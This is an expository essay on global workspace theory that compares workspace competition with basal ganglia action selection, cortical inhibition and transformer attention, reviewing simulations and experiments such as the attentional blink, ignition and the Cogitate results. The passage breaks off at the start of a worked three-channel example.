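# Selection without conscious access: basal ganglia, cortical lateral inhibition and the search for workspace competition in neural networks

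## Conscious access, the global workspace and competition

Global workspace theory is one of the leading scientific accounts of consciousness. The psychologist Bernard Baars published it in 1988, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later developed a neuronal version. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel and unconsciously, handling faces, sounds, grammar or posture. Their products compete to enter a shared store of limited capacity, the global workspace, and the few that succeed become available to the other processes. The theory holds that only the content that enters the workspace is conscious.

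Many other kinds of competition occur in the brain. The basal ganglia, a group of nuclei beneath the cortex, hold possible actions under constant inhibition and release some of them. Inhibitory circuits within the cortex let strong signals suppress weak ones. Both select among candidates, yet neuroscientists do not usually identify either with becoming conscious of something. *Global workspace theory of consciousness* (Baars, 2005) lists as a testable question why the thalamus and cortex support conscious experience when the basal ganglia and cerebellum, which are comparably large, do not. An answer has to identify something that the workspace has and the other forms of competition lack. The same question arises for large language models, which contain many mechanisms that favour one signal over another. In 2026 a team at the AI company Anthropic proposed that one set of internal directions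 in such a model works as a global workspace.

### Access and experience

The word "conscious" has at least two meanings, which the philosopher Ned Block distinguished in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). He called a state phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as when one tastes coffee or has a headache. He conceded that he could not define this without circularity and could only point to examples. A state is access-conscious if its content is available as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block gave the speech condition the least weight because he wanted animals without language, such as chimpanzees, to qualify.

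Block's main example is blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but they can guess well above chance whether an experimenter flashed an X or an O there. Information about the letter clearly reaches some part of the brain and affects what the patient says. Block did not count this as access, because the patient cannot use "there is an X" as a premise until he has heard his own guess, and he does not act on the information unprompted.

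Block then imagined a "superblindsight" patient who learns to prompt himself, so that the knowledge that there is an X pops into his head while he insists that he sees nothing. The perceptual content would be access-conscious without being phenomenally conscious. Block knew of no such patient, and he meant the case to show only that the two kinds of consciousness could in principle occur separately. As a possible case of phenomenal consciousness without access consciousness, he suggested an animal that still has experiences after brain damage has destroyed its centres of reasoning and rational control.

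Two of the differences Block drew between phenomenal and access consciousness bear on the puzzle about competition. First, access is a functional notion, so whether a content is access-conscious depends on what the rest of the system can do with it and cannot be determined by what happens inside a single module. Second, access can come and go. Every pain has to feel like pain, but a thought that is accessible now may not be accessible in an hour, much as Block's car is accessible to him until his wife takes it. A signal can therefore be very strong within its own circuit, and beat every rival there, without being accessible.

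Researchers disagree about whether global workspace theory explains both notions of consciousness or only access. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, reports the view that the theory covers only access and leaves open why broadcast should come with any experience. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) interprets the theory as saying that presence in the workspace makes a content conscious in both senses. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) also take the stronger view, but argue for it differently. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they write that the entry of information into the workspace is what people call being conscious of it, "nothing more, nothing less".

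Block's distinction is disputed. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, argue that access and phenomenal character are two necessary conditions for one thing, so a state that meets only one of them is unconscious. Phillips (2026), in *In defense of a distinction*, replies that restating Block's distinction in terms of conditions loses nothing, and that Mudrik and colleagues give no grounds for ruling out a state that meets only one condition. Phillips seems right that a definition cannot settle the matter. The comparison between the workspace and other contests does not depend on this dispute, because competition, capacity and broadcast are facts about function and bear primarily on conscious access, the availability of a content for report, reasoning and flexible control of behaviour. Whether experience accompanies access is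 a further question.

### The workspace, from demons to neurons

The idea that the mind consists of competing processes predates Baars. In the 1950s Oliver Selfridge designed Pandemonium, a program architecture in which many small processes, or "demons", compete. The review *The conscious access hypothesis* (2008) quotes John McCarthy's 1959 suggestion about Pandemonium that whatever goes on within the demons could be the unconscious part of thought, and that the conscious part could be what they are "publicly shouting for each other to hear". McCarthy's distinction depends on who can hear the result, and competition among the demons plays little part in it.

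Baars took the architecture from cognitive science, where Allen Newell and his co-workers had shown that many separate knowledge sources could use a shared "blackboard" to solve problems that none could solve alone. Baars pictures it as a theatre. Attention is a spotlight on the stage of immediate memory, and we are conscious of what it lights up. An audience of expert networks sits in the dark and receives whatever the spotlight picks out. Stan Franklin's IDA, one software version of the architecture, negotiated new postings with US Navy sailors by email. It sent the meaning of each message to many small specialised programs, and any with something to contribute could respond. IDA shows that such an architecture can do useful work, but Baars noted that simulations of this kind do not prove that the brain has one.

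In Baars's scheme, the basal ganglia are part of the audience. Conscious contents activate them, along with the hippocampus and some regions of cortex, but he did not believe that they directly support conscious experience. This classification does not explain why they belong in the audience. *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, a 2023 comparison that sides with a rival theory, fairly objects that Baars's version identifies neither the physical workspace nor the nature of the competition that determines which contents enter it. If any contest counts as competition, then competition does not distinguish the workspace from a circuit that selects an arm movement.

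The neuronal version of the theory, set out by Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998) in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, divides the brain into two computational spaces. One is a set of specialised processors for perception, movement, memory, evaluation and attention. The other is a single workspace of heavily interconnected neurons with long-range axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals. In the more recent account by Dehaene and Naccache, these neurons are spread throughout the brain but are densest in prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. They amplify a selected representation, sustain it and share it across the cortex. A representation enters the workspace through a sudden, self-sustaining spread of activity that the theory's proponents call ignition.

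*Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001) lists three findings that the neuronal hypothesis has to explain. Much processing happens without consciousness, attention is a prerequisite for consciousness, and some tasks require consciousness, such as holding information over time, combining operations in new ways and spontaneously starting an intentional act. The workspace is also narrow. In his 2026 lectures at the Collège de France, Dehaene describes a single coalition of processors sending its outputs to the workspace at any given moment. Inattentional blindness is a famous illustration of this limit. People busy following a basketball can miss someone in a gorilla suit who walks through the middle of the scene.

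### Four conditions

Researchers who want to know whether some other system has a workspace, an animal or a computer program, need the theory in a form that they can check. One formulation, devised for AI systems, breaks it into four conditions of increasing strength:

1. The system has several specialised modules that can work in parallel.
2. The modules feed a workspace of limited capacity. Since it holds less than the modules do together, there is a bottleneck, and some form of selective attention decides what passes through.
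3. The workspace broadcasts its contents, so that every module can read them.
4. Selection depends on the current state of the workspace as well as on new input, so that the system can query one module after another in the course of a complex task.

A system can meet the first two conditions even if information flows in only one direction, with several input modules feeding a narrow channel that drives an output. The third condition rules this out because "every module" includes the input modules, so content that has already won the competition must be able to influence their later processing.

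The fourth is easiest to see in an example. Suppose someone has lost her keys. The goal of finding them is in the workspace, and it prompts a memory of the coat she wore yesterday. That memory enters the workspace and changes what her visual system picks out as she scans the hallway. The content that wins one competition therefore helps to decide the next. A mechanism that always lets the strongest input through, whatever the person is trying to do, would not produce such a sequence.

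Of these conditions, only the second involves competition, and the fourth qualifies it. A circuit that only selects among candidates meets some of the conditions for a workspace, but whether it is one also depends on what happens to the selected candidate afterwards.

The conditions do not specify how many modules a broadcast must reach to count as global, or how to classify a system with several smaller workspaces that serve overlapping sets of modules. The need for a bottleneck is also open to doubt. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) points out that a limited brain needs a selective clearing-house to avoid overload, whereas a high-capacity AI system might make large amounts of information available to many subsystems without a special workspace. If so, competition might be a consequence of scarce capacity in brains rather than a requirement for access. The conditions also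 provide evidence about consciousness rather than a pass-or-fail test. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) recommends using indicators derived from theories of this kind to adjust one's confidence that a particular system is conscious.

### Contrast cases

A contrast case is a system that selects among candidates but that people do not usually credit with conscious access. It can be used to test a proposed criterion for conscious access, such as the claim that a content is consciously accessed whenever it beats its rivals for a limited resource. The basal ganglia meet this criterion because they help settle whether a person reaches left or right with one hand, which cannot do both at once. So either the criterion is too broad, or people are wrong to deny that selection in the basal ganglia amounts to conscious access.

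Nearly everyone changes a criterion for consciousness when a very simple system meets it. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) discusses a network in which two peripheral neurons connect to a small recurrent workspace, meaning one whose activity feeds back into itself. This network meets global workspace theory's functional criteria for consciousness. The paper also discusses the philosopher Jonathan Birch's distinction between a cautious and an ambitious reading of the theory. On the cautious reading, the theory implies only that a global broadcast network is sufficient for consciousness in healthy adult humans, so the small network poses no problem. On the ambitious reading, modules that compete for a workspace with global broadcast are evidence of consciousness wherever they occur. Anyone who wants to apply the theory to a language model needs something closer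 to the ambitious reading, and so has to explain why the small network does not count.

There is some reason to treat "the basal ganglia have nothing to do with access" as only a working judgement. In *Open and closed loops*, Trapp, Schroll and Hamker (2012) present a computational framework in which a content becomes conscious when activity circulates in closed loops, which run from a group of cortical cells through structures beneath the cortex and back to the same cells. They propose that the basal ganglia help to make contents globally available by switching these loops on and off or by shaping them during learning, though they do not claim that consciousness "resides" there. In support, they cite a brain-imaging study in which the anaesthetic propofol weakened the connections between the putamen, one of the basal ganglia, and other regions, while those between thalamus and cortex were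 relatively well preserved. This finding lends the proposal only modest support, because it concerns how conscious a person is overall, not which content becomes conscious.

A single case of competition without conscious access shows that competition is not sufficient for access, but it does not test whether competition is necessary. It also does not show which missing feature matters. The basal ganglia differ from the workspace in their location, in what they select and in how widely the result spreads, and any of these might be the relevant difference. Narrowing down the possibilities takes several cases, each lacking a different feature.

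### Excitation, inhibition and winner-take-all

Most of these contests use excitation and inhibition. A neuron that excites another makes it more likely to fire, and one that inhibits another makes it less likely to fire. Two groups of neurons compete when each receives its own input and inhibits the other.

The outcome of the competition depends on the strength of the inhibition. Suppose unit A receives an input of 10 and unit B an input of 8, and each unit's activity equals its input minus *w* times the other's activity, with a floor of zero. If *w* is 0.5, A settles at 8 and B at 4, so both stay active but the gap between them grows from 2 in the inputs to 4 in the outputs. If *w* is 1.5, A settles at 10 and B drops to zero, because 8 minus 15 is below the floor. In this winner-take-all outcome, only the strongest candidate stays active.

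In the second setting, the outcome depends on history as well as on input strength. If B is already fully active when A's input arrives, B's activity of 8 subtracts 12 from A's input of 10, and A stays silent even though its input is stronger. Two units that inhibit each other by subtraction can therefore produce both a sharp all-or-none result and a winner that persists against a stronger rival, so neither can by itself be a mark of consciousness.

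The neuronal workspace also selects by inhibition. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* (2021), a scoping review, describes simulations in which a subset of workspace neurons becomes active and defines the conscious content while inhibition suppresses the rest, which prevents several ignitions at once. Since systems that select without conscious access also use inhibition, something else must distinguish the workspace from them.

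### How a transformer works

The transformer is the kind of neural network behind current large language models. It turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, usually a list of thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vectors at all token positions to compute updates, which it adds to those vectors. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Layers add to this total, so what an early layer contributes stays available to later layers unless one of them overwrites it.

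Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information between positions, and a small feedforward network, which processes each position separately. At each position, a head scores that position and all the earlier ones for relevance. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, an operation called softmax. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then brings in information from each position in proportion to its weight. More weight for one position means less for the others, so this is a soft kind of competition, in which even the lowest-scoring position keeps some weight.

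After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into the output distribution, which gives the probability that each token comes next. The program draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Within one forward pass of a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, whereas activity in the brain circulates between cortex and thalamus. Dehaene and Naccache consider this a key difference from the brain's workspace, though they grant that a model forms a loop when it generates tokens and reads them back. Because the transformer's design, as they also note, does not separate closed-off modules from a global workspace, any workspace in a trained language model must have developed during training.

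## How contents compete for entry to the workspace in the brain

The neuronal version of global workspace theory describes the competition for access in enough detail to simulate on a computer. That description is the standard for judging the other forms of competition in brains and language models. Researchers specify the circuit in simulations, then run experiments to test whether real brains behave as the circuit does. Most of these experiments present the same faint or brief stimulus many times and compare the trials in which people notice it with those in which they miss it.

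### The 2003 simulation

Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux (2003), in *A neuronal network model linking subjective reports and objective physiological data*, simulated a network of neurons to explain how brain activity relates to what people report seeing. They tested it on the attentional blink, in which people who have just noticed one target in a rapid stream of images often miss a second that follows within about 400 milliseconds, although they would have seen it on its own.

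The network is a chain of areas, from early ones that respond to the stimulus to higher ones that play the part of the workspace. In the early areas, the two targets activate separate groups of cells that do not interfere with each other. In the higher areas, the groups inhibit each other. A trial with two targets then runs as follows:

1. The first target activates its cells in the early areas, and the activity climbs to the higher areas.
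2. Long-distance excitatory connections carry activity from the higher areas back to the cells it came from. Those cells respond more strongly and drive the higher areas harder in turn. Once this loop is strong enough, the activity sustains itself after the target has gone. This is ignition.
3. The active cells in the higher areas also excite inhibitory neurons, which suppress the groups of cells that represent other contents.
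4. When the second target arrives, its activity climbs through the early areas as usual, but inhibition is holding down its cells in the higher areas. Its own loop does not form, and the activity dies away.
5. The first target's activity eventually fades, the inhibition lifts, and a new target can enter.

A target that would ignite an idle network fails to do so if it arrives while another content occupies the higher areas, as happens between two units that inhibit each other.

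The content occupying the workspace can also arise within the brain. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, simulated many columns of cells in the thalamus and cortex, linked by long-range excitatory connections. Even without input, the network would suddenly ignite into one of many possible coherent states. While such a state lasted, it could block the processing of external stimuli. They propose this as a model of inattentional blindness, as in the case of the unseen gorilla.

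The 2003 simulation depends on inhibition to shut out the second target, so a circuit that uses inhibition can still be a workspace. The P3b, a slow positive wave in scalp recordings that often accompanies conscious report, may be a sign of such inhibition. *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* describes one interpretation, in which the wave reflects the net inhibition of cell assemblies irrelevant to the accessed content. The simulated workspace differs from a simple winner-take-all circuit because of the long-distance excitation in step 2, which makes the winner self-sustaining and spreads it beyond the place where it won.

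### Ignition as a threshold

The 2003 network was small, and its areas formed a simple hierarchy. In *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025) simulated 40 areas of the macaque cortex, using connection strengths from anatomical data. Each area has two groups of excitatory neurons and one group of inhibitory neurons. To simulate a faint flash, the researchers injected a small current for 50 milliseconds into the model's primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex.

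V1 responded roughly in proportion to the current, and its activity then faded. In many prefrontal and parietal areas, activity either jumped to a high level at around 200 milliseconds and stayed there or fell back to baseline, with no late activity settling in between. Only random noise differed between the two kinds of trial, since the stimulus and the network were identical.

To find out why, the team reduced the model to a single area with one excitatory and one inhibitory group. Without a stimulus, this circuit has two resting states, with excitation close to 0 or close to 0.5. Between them, at about 0.2, is an unstable point above which activity rises and below which it falls. A stimulus temporarily removes the low resting state, so activity starts to climb towards the high one. Such a change in the number or stability of a system's resting states is called a bifurcation. When the stimulus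 ends, the low state returns. If activity has reached only 0.15, it falls back to 0 and the model misses the stimulus, but if it has reached 0.25, it continues to 0.5 without further input. A stronger stimulus makes activity more likely to pass the unstable point before the stimulus ends.

Klatzmann and colleagues presented only one stimulus at a time, so their simulations show ignition without a rival. With a rival, modest inhibition can turn a hit into a miss, because the threshold magnifies its effect. For example, if a second content would have reached 0.25 by itself, but inhibition from a content already in the high state takes off 0.1, the second content ends at 0.15, below the threshold, and falls back to 0.

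The team also searched for the wiring that makes ignition possible. In some versions of the model, nothing stayed active after the stimulus, and in others the entire cortex did. When forward and feedback connections differed, activity persisted only in association areas, which combine information from several senses and other sources. Forward connections had to excite mainly excitatory cells, through fast AMPA receptors. Feedback connections had to reach both excitatory and inhibitory cells, with a larger contribution from slower NMDA receptors. In this version, the ignited higher areas on balance inhibited the lower ones. So in the larger model, too, inhibition is part of how the winning content affects the rest of the cortex.

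The researchers tuned the model so that one prefrontal area would have two stable states, so all-or-none activity in that area is not a finding. But about 17 areas behaved this way, and in the others the behavior followed from the anatomy. The model also implied that the share of NMDA receptors should fall from sensory to association areas. Measurements of receptor density across 109 regions of the macaque cortex showed this decline, with a correlation of −0.81 between a region's NMDA share and its position in the hierarchy. This supports the wiring in the model, but it does not show that an animal is conscious of whatever ignites the circuit. Testing that requires animals or people who can indicate what they perceive.

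### Seen and missed at threshold

In *The threshold for conscious report*, Van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues (2018) trained monkeys to report with their eyes whether they had seen a faint circle, which appeared for 50 milliseconds on half of the trials. After a delay of 450 milliseconds, a monkey looked at the place where the circle had been, or at a grey dot if it had seen nothing. The monkeys reported a circle on only about 5 to 10 per cent of the empty trials. During the task, the researchers recorded neural activity in V1, the later visual area V4 and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

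With the faintest circles, V1 activity on misses was 46 per cent of its level on hits at the same contrast, and V4 activity was only 14 per cent, so most of the signal was lost within the visual system. With the easiest circles, V4 activity on misses was 83 per cent of its level on hits, but prefrontal activity was only 22 per cent. These stronger signals got through the visual areas but were mostly lost later.

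V1 and V4 responded at least as strongly to easy circles that the monkeys missed as to difficult circles that they reported, so the strength of a signal in visual cortex did not determine whether the animal could report it. A signal can also reach the front of the brain without being reported. Sergent (2005), in *Dynamique de l'accès à la conscience*, cites recordings in which neurons in the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area involved in voluntary eye movements, responded to stimuli that monkeys reported not detecting.

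Van Vugt and colleagues reproduced their results with a model of only five units, one for the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye and four for successive areas of cortex. Strong two-way connections between the parietal and frontal units let activity sustain itself once it passed a certain level. Noise occasionally pushed the model over that level without a stimulus, which corresponds to a false alarm. Part of the variation in the monkeys' responses also arose before the circle appeared. By combining measures such as pupil size and brain rhythms just before the stimulus, the researchers could predict hits and misses with close to 60 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50.

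The prefrontal recording is the weak point of this experiment. The recorded neurons help to plan eye movements, and the monkeys gave their answers with eye movements. A clear difference between hits and misses might therefore reflect the plan to look at the circle rather than conscious access to it. Van Vugt and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two.

In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, Sergent and colleagues (2021) recorded the brain's electrical activity from the scalp while people listened to sounds, sometimes without a task. At each moment after a sound, they tested whether responses to repeated presentations clustered around one value or two. Until about 250 milliseconds there was one cluster, which shifted as the sound became stronger. Then the responses split in two, with sustained late activity on some trials and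 none on others, even though the sound was the same. Without a task, frontal and parietal areas still showed the split, but activity in premotor areas, which prepare movements, disappeared. The late activity also predicted what people reported when the researchers interrupted task-free listening at random moments to ask what was on their minds.

This is the best evidence that two-state responses are more than preparation for an answer, and it extends earlier results from vision to hearing. But *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks*, which studied people who did not have to report what they saw, was less favourable to ignition. It found that signals that did not depend on report were early and brief, whereas late and persistent signals, including the P3 family of waves, appeared when participants had to report. It also found early changes in subcortical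 structures, including the thalamus.

The two results suggest different answers to whether late activity survives when no report is required. The studies tested different senses and used different analyses, so neither result refutes the other. A sensible reading is that conscious access often occurs with a late split of activity into two states, but that no single brain wave is a reliable sign of it. Much of the P3b's size may come from the task.

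Recordings from inside the skull support the idea that the spread of activity matters. Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, recorded from ten patients while words flashed on a screen. On some trials a visual mask kept the patients from seeing the word. Masked words still produced activity in several cortical areas, mostly within the first 300 milliseconds, but distant areas did not become coherent with one another. The masked and visible displays differed physically, so this comparison is less clean than one between identical stimuli.

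### Two targets at once

In threshold experiments, a single content either enters the workspace or fails to, and it competes only with noise. Competition between contents requires at least two of them, as in the attentional blink. Dehaene (2026) brings together two decades of experiments on this kind of competition in *La temporalité du traitement conscient*, a lecture at the Collège de France.

In one of these, Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene showed people a rapid series of letter strings containing two targets, first XOOX or OXXO and then a number word such as *cinq*, French for five. Participants rated how visible the word had been on a scale with many steps. Their ratings clustered at the two ends, so they mostly either saw the word or did not. Brain waves at 96 and 180 milliseconds after the word were the same in both cases. The recordings diverged suddenly at around 270 milliseconds,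 and the late waves, at 436 and 576 milliseconds, were either fully present or absent. A wave that normally reflects the processing of a word's meaning could survive at least partly on trials where people did not see the word. In the 2003 simulation, the second target similarly passes through the early stages and fails at the last one.

The attentional blink seems to depend on conscious access to the first target and not on responding to it. Nieuwenstein and colleagues found that the blink occurs even when people do not have to do anything with the first target. When the researchers made the first target so faint that people saw it only some of the time, people were worse at reporting the second target only on trials where they saw the first. This is expected if the two targets compete for the workspace, and hard to explain if they interfere in early visual areas.

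However, the attentional blink may have several parts, which is a reason not to attribute the whole effect to one gate. Halder, Raya and Sridharan (2025) separate subcomponents with different neural bases in *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink*.

A second content is sometimes delayed rather than lost. If nothing masks the second stimulus, people usually respond to it correctly but late, a delay called the psychological refractory period. Mariano Sigman and Dehaene asked people to compare a number with their right hand and judge the pitch of a tone with their left, and they started the tone 0, 300, 900 or 1,200 milliseconds after the number. The early brain response to the tone always came at the same time after the tone's onset, but its late positive wave was delayed by the first task when the two tasks overlapped. The brain responses to the first task did not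 change.

Marti and colleagues produced both effects in a single experiment. People judged whether a tone was high or low and then looked for a Y or a Z in a rapid stream of letters. Sometimes they missed the letter, and sometimes they saw it but responded late. In a follow-up published in 2015, Marti, King and Dehaene trained classifiers to recognise the brain's response to the target letter when the two tasks were far apart in time, then applied them to trials where the tasks were close together. Early processing of the letter was almost unaffected. On trials where people missed it, activity was weaker within about 300 milliseconds after the letter appeared, and the late stage of processing failed. On trials where they saw it but responded late, the late stage was weaker, delayed and more spread out in time. The response to the tone hardly changed, and on the missed-letter trials it looked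 as it would have without a second task.

According to *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking*, the standard account of the delay places the bottleneck in choosing a response. Perception and movement for two tasks can overlap, but people choose only one response at a time. *Parsing a Cognitive Task* (Sigman and Dehaene, 2005) models the delay similarly, with a central decision stage that accumulates noisy evidence and handles only one task at a time. The delay alone therefore cannot show that conscious access is the scarce resource, because a brain might choose a response without a workspace. The blink is better evidence, since it occurs even when the first target calls for no response.

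People's estimates of the delay give some support to the access interpretation. Corallo, Sackur, Dehaene and Sigman asked participants to estimate how long they had taken on each task. Their estimates were accurate for a single task. When two tasks overlapped, responses to the second became much slower, but the estimates for it stayed the same. In later work by Marti and colleagues, participants judged that the second stimulus had arrived at or after the end of the first task. They seem to have been unaware of the time the second stimulus spent waiting. A content that loses the competition can therefore still win it later, and stays inaccessible until it does.

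An attentional cue can rescue a content in the same way. Claire Sergent and colleagues flashed a faint striped pattern for 50 milliseconds, then drew attention to its location after it had disappeared. With the late cue, people judged the orientation of the stripes more accurately and reported seeing the pattern better. Her group has since repeated the result several times and extended it to sounds, and one independent group has replicated it.

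The most useful experiment for telling kinds of selection apart is one by Marti and Dehaene from 2017. Participants saw 12 images at a rate of nine per second and had to report the one in a green frame. The researchers could decode the identity of every image from brain activity, so the visual system processed all of them. At around 170 milliseconds, the brain amplified a few plausible candidates to different degrees. At around 370 milliseconds, activity favoured one image in an all-or-none way, and this later selection matched what people reported, even when they reported the wrong image. The same images competed at both stages, in the same brain and on the same trial, but only the later stage corresponded to access, and the earlier competition did not yet decide what the person could report.

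### The Cogitate results

The most demanding test of ignition so far came from the Cogitate Consortium, which was set up to test global neuronal workspace theory against integrated information theory. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how far the parts of a system form an integrated whole, and places it mainly in the back of the cortex. Proponents of both theories and a group of neutral researchers agreed in advance what each theory predicted and which results would count against it. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the results.

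The 256 participants looked at clearly visible pictures, such as faces, objects and letters, which stayed on the screen for different lengths of time. Different groups had brain scans, magnetic recordings from outside the head or electrical recordings from inside the skull. The workspace theory's crucial prediction was that the prefrontal cortex should ignite a second time when a picture disappeared. At that point, the person's experience changes from seeing a face, for example, to seeing an empty screen, so the workspace should take in new content.

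The researchers found no general sign of this second ignition. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper on measurement in consciousness research, points out that this null result is hard to dismiss as poor measurement, because other parts of the brain responded strongly when the picture disappeared and the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when it appeared. The prefrontal cortex also carried less information about some features of the pictures than the theory implied. In the theory's favour, frontal areas did contain information about what people were seeing, and their activity synchronised with early visual areas in a way that depended on the content. The sustained synchrony that integrated information theory predicted within the back of the cortex did not appear, so that theory fared no better, and the consortium did not declare a winner.

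The workspace theory's proponents have published their own reading of the same data, and Dehaene and Naccache still listed ignition among the well-established signatures of conscious access in 2026. The proponents could argue that participants had no reason to care when a picture vanished. If the workspace takes in only what receives attention, a disappearance that nobody attended to would cause no ignition, and participants did not report after each picture whether they had noticed it vanish. This reply is reasonable, but the proponents had agreed to the prediction beforehand, and they would now need an independent way to tell which disappearances people had accessed. Otherwise they could always treat the absence of ignition as proof that there was no access.

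The Cogitate experiment showed easily visible pictures one at a time, so we can learn little from it about whether an accessed content shuts out a second one. Its results do count against the idea that every change in what a person experiences comes with a burst of prefrontal activity. Anyone who uses ignition as a criterion has to account for this, especially when concluding that a circuit has no workspace competition because it lacks such a burst. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

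## How the basal ganglia select actions

A rat has separate circuits for eating, drinking and running away, and all of them can be active at once, but it has only one set of muscles. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, call this a selection problem. It arises whenever two or more systems compete for a limited resource, so the definition also covers the global workspace. They propose that the basal ganglia evolved as the vertebrate brain's central device for settling such conflicts. This is now one of the leading accounts of what the basal ganglia do, though some researchers now doubt that these nuclei make the choice.

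### The argument for a central switch

Redgrave and colleagues first describe what a good selector must do. Each competing system needs a salience, a measure of how strongly current conditions support its action. Nearby food and low energy reserves both raise the salience of eating. The selector should normally favour the action with the highest salience, so all saliences must be on a common scale. If one action has a slight lead, the selector should select it quickly and completely, and the losing actions should not interfere with it. An action should stop once it has succeeded or clearly failed, and a more urgent one should be able to interrupt it.

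If a selector always chose the most salient action, a hungry and thirsty rat would keep switching between eating and drinking. Eating reduces hunger, so the salience of eating would soon drop just below that of drinking. The rat would then drink, but return to the food after a few sips. Redgrave and colleagues call this dithering. One remedy is positive feedback that increases support for whichever action is under way.

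They then compare three ways of building a selector. In a robot architecture designed by Rodney Brooks, layers of behaviour have a fixed ranking, and higher layers can override lower ones. This works for a few goals, but a good ranking becomes hard to find as the designer adds behaviours, and adult vertebrates seem to choose more flexibly. In the second design, every competitor inhibits every other, which takes *n*(*n* − 1) connections for *n* competitors and 2*n* more for a newcomer. The third design is a central switch with one connection from each competitor and one back to it, which takes only 2*n* connections and two more for a newcomer.

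| Competitors | Pairwise inhibition | Central switch | Adding one more, pairwise | Adding one more, central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 200 | 200 | 2 |

The saving matters most when the competitors are far apart, because long connections take more material and energy to build and run. Redgrave and colleagues argue for a central switch only where the competitors lie in widely separated parts of the brain. They expect pairwise inhibition to do the selecting in many local circuits, including some inside the basal ganglia.

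Counting connections favours shared inhibition over pairwise wiring, but a brain could arrange shared inhibition without a separate organ. *Decision-making and action selection in insects* (Barron, Gurney and colleagues, 2015) describes a scheme in which all competitors excite one pool of inhibitory neurons, which inhibits them all. This takes about two connections per competitor, as a central switch does. Redgrave and colleagues also argue, independently of the count, that if selection has its own circuit, evolution can alter how an animal perceives or moves without upsetting how it chooses.

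### Constant inhibition and focused release

The basal ganglia receive most of their input through two structures, the striatum and the subthalamic nucleus. Nearly the whole cortex projects to both, as do parts of the thalamus and the limbic system, which is involved in emotion and memory. Their output comes mainly from the internal segment of the globus pallidus and the pars reticulata of the substantia nigra. Neurons in these output nuclei fire constantly and inhibit their targets in the thalamus and brainstem, so at rest the basal ganglia suppress many possible actions.

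The direct pathway releases the brake that the output neurons of the basal ganglia keep on their targets. When cortical activity excites a group of cells in the striatum, those cells inhibit a matching group of output neurons. The output neurons fall silent, which frees their target to act. Neuroscientists call this disinhibition. It does not drive the movement itself, but lets a command that travels straight from the cortex or brainstem to the motor system take effect. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that branches of the same fibres carry a copy of that command to the striatum.

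Two other pathways strengthen the brake. In the indirect pathway, other striatal cells inhibit the external segment of the globus pallidus, which normally restrains the subthalamic nucleus. The subthalamic nucleus then becomes more active and excites the output neurons. In the hyperdirect pathway, the cortex excites the subthalamic nucleus without going through the striatum. This signal arrives sooner than the one from the striatum and spreads over many output neurons. It may briefly pause whatever the animal is doing, allowing a new choice. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* (Coizet, Al Tannir and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a feeding animal that must stop eating before it can respond to a predator.

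The pathways keep signals for different actions or body parts at least partly separate, in parallel channels. Many channels form loops that leave a region of cortex, pass through the basal ganglia and thalamus, and return to the same region. Coizet and colleagues describe similar loops with the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that turns the eyes and head, and with other parts of the brainstem. These loops are probably older than the cortical ones, since the basal ganglia existed in roughly their present form before the cortex evolved. In *To Wait or Not to Wait*, Yasuda and Hikosaka (2017) studied the route to the superior colliculus in monkeys that had to look at a target either immediately or after a delay. They hypothesized that output from the substantia nigra to the superior colliculus suppresses whichever eye movement conflicts with the one the monkey needs.

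Stimulating the two pathways supports the idea that basal ganglia output acts as a brake on movement. In *Control of basal ganglia output by direct and indirect pathway projection neurons* (2013), researchers used light to activate striatal cells of one pathway or the other. Each pathway excited some output neurons and inhibited others, a more mixed pattern than the textbook diagram shows. But the ability of direct-pathway stimulation to start movement was associated with the output neurons it inhibited, and the ability of indirect-pathway stimulation to suppress movement depended most on those it excited.

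### A worked example

Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave later turned the proposal into a computational model. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2024) describes the model and a later extension that adds loops through the thalamus. In the model, selection depends on the contrast between focused inhibition from the striatum and diffuse excitation from the subthalamic nucleus.

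A much simpler version with three channels shows how the contrast works. Suppose that each output unit's activity is 0.1, plus half the summed salience of all the channels, minus its own channel's salience, with a floor of zero:

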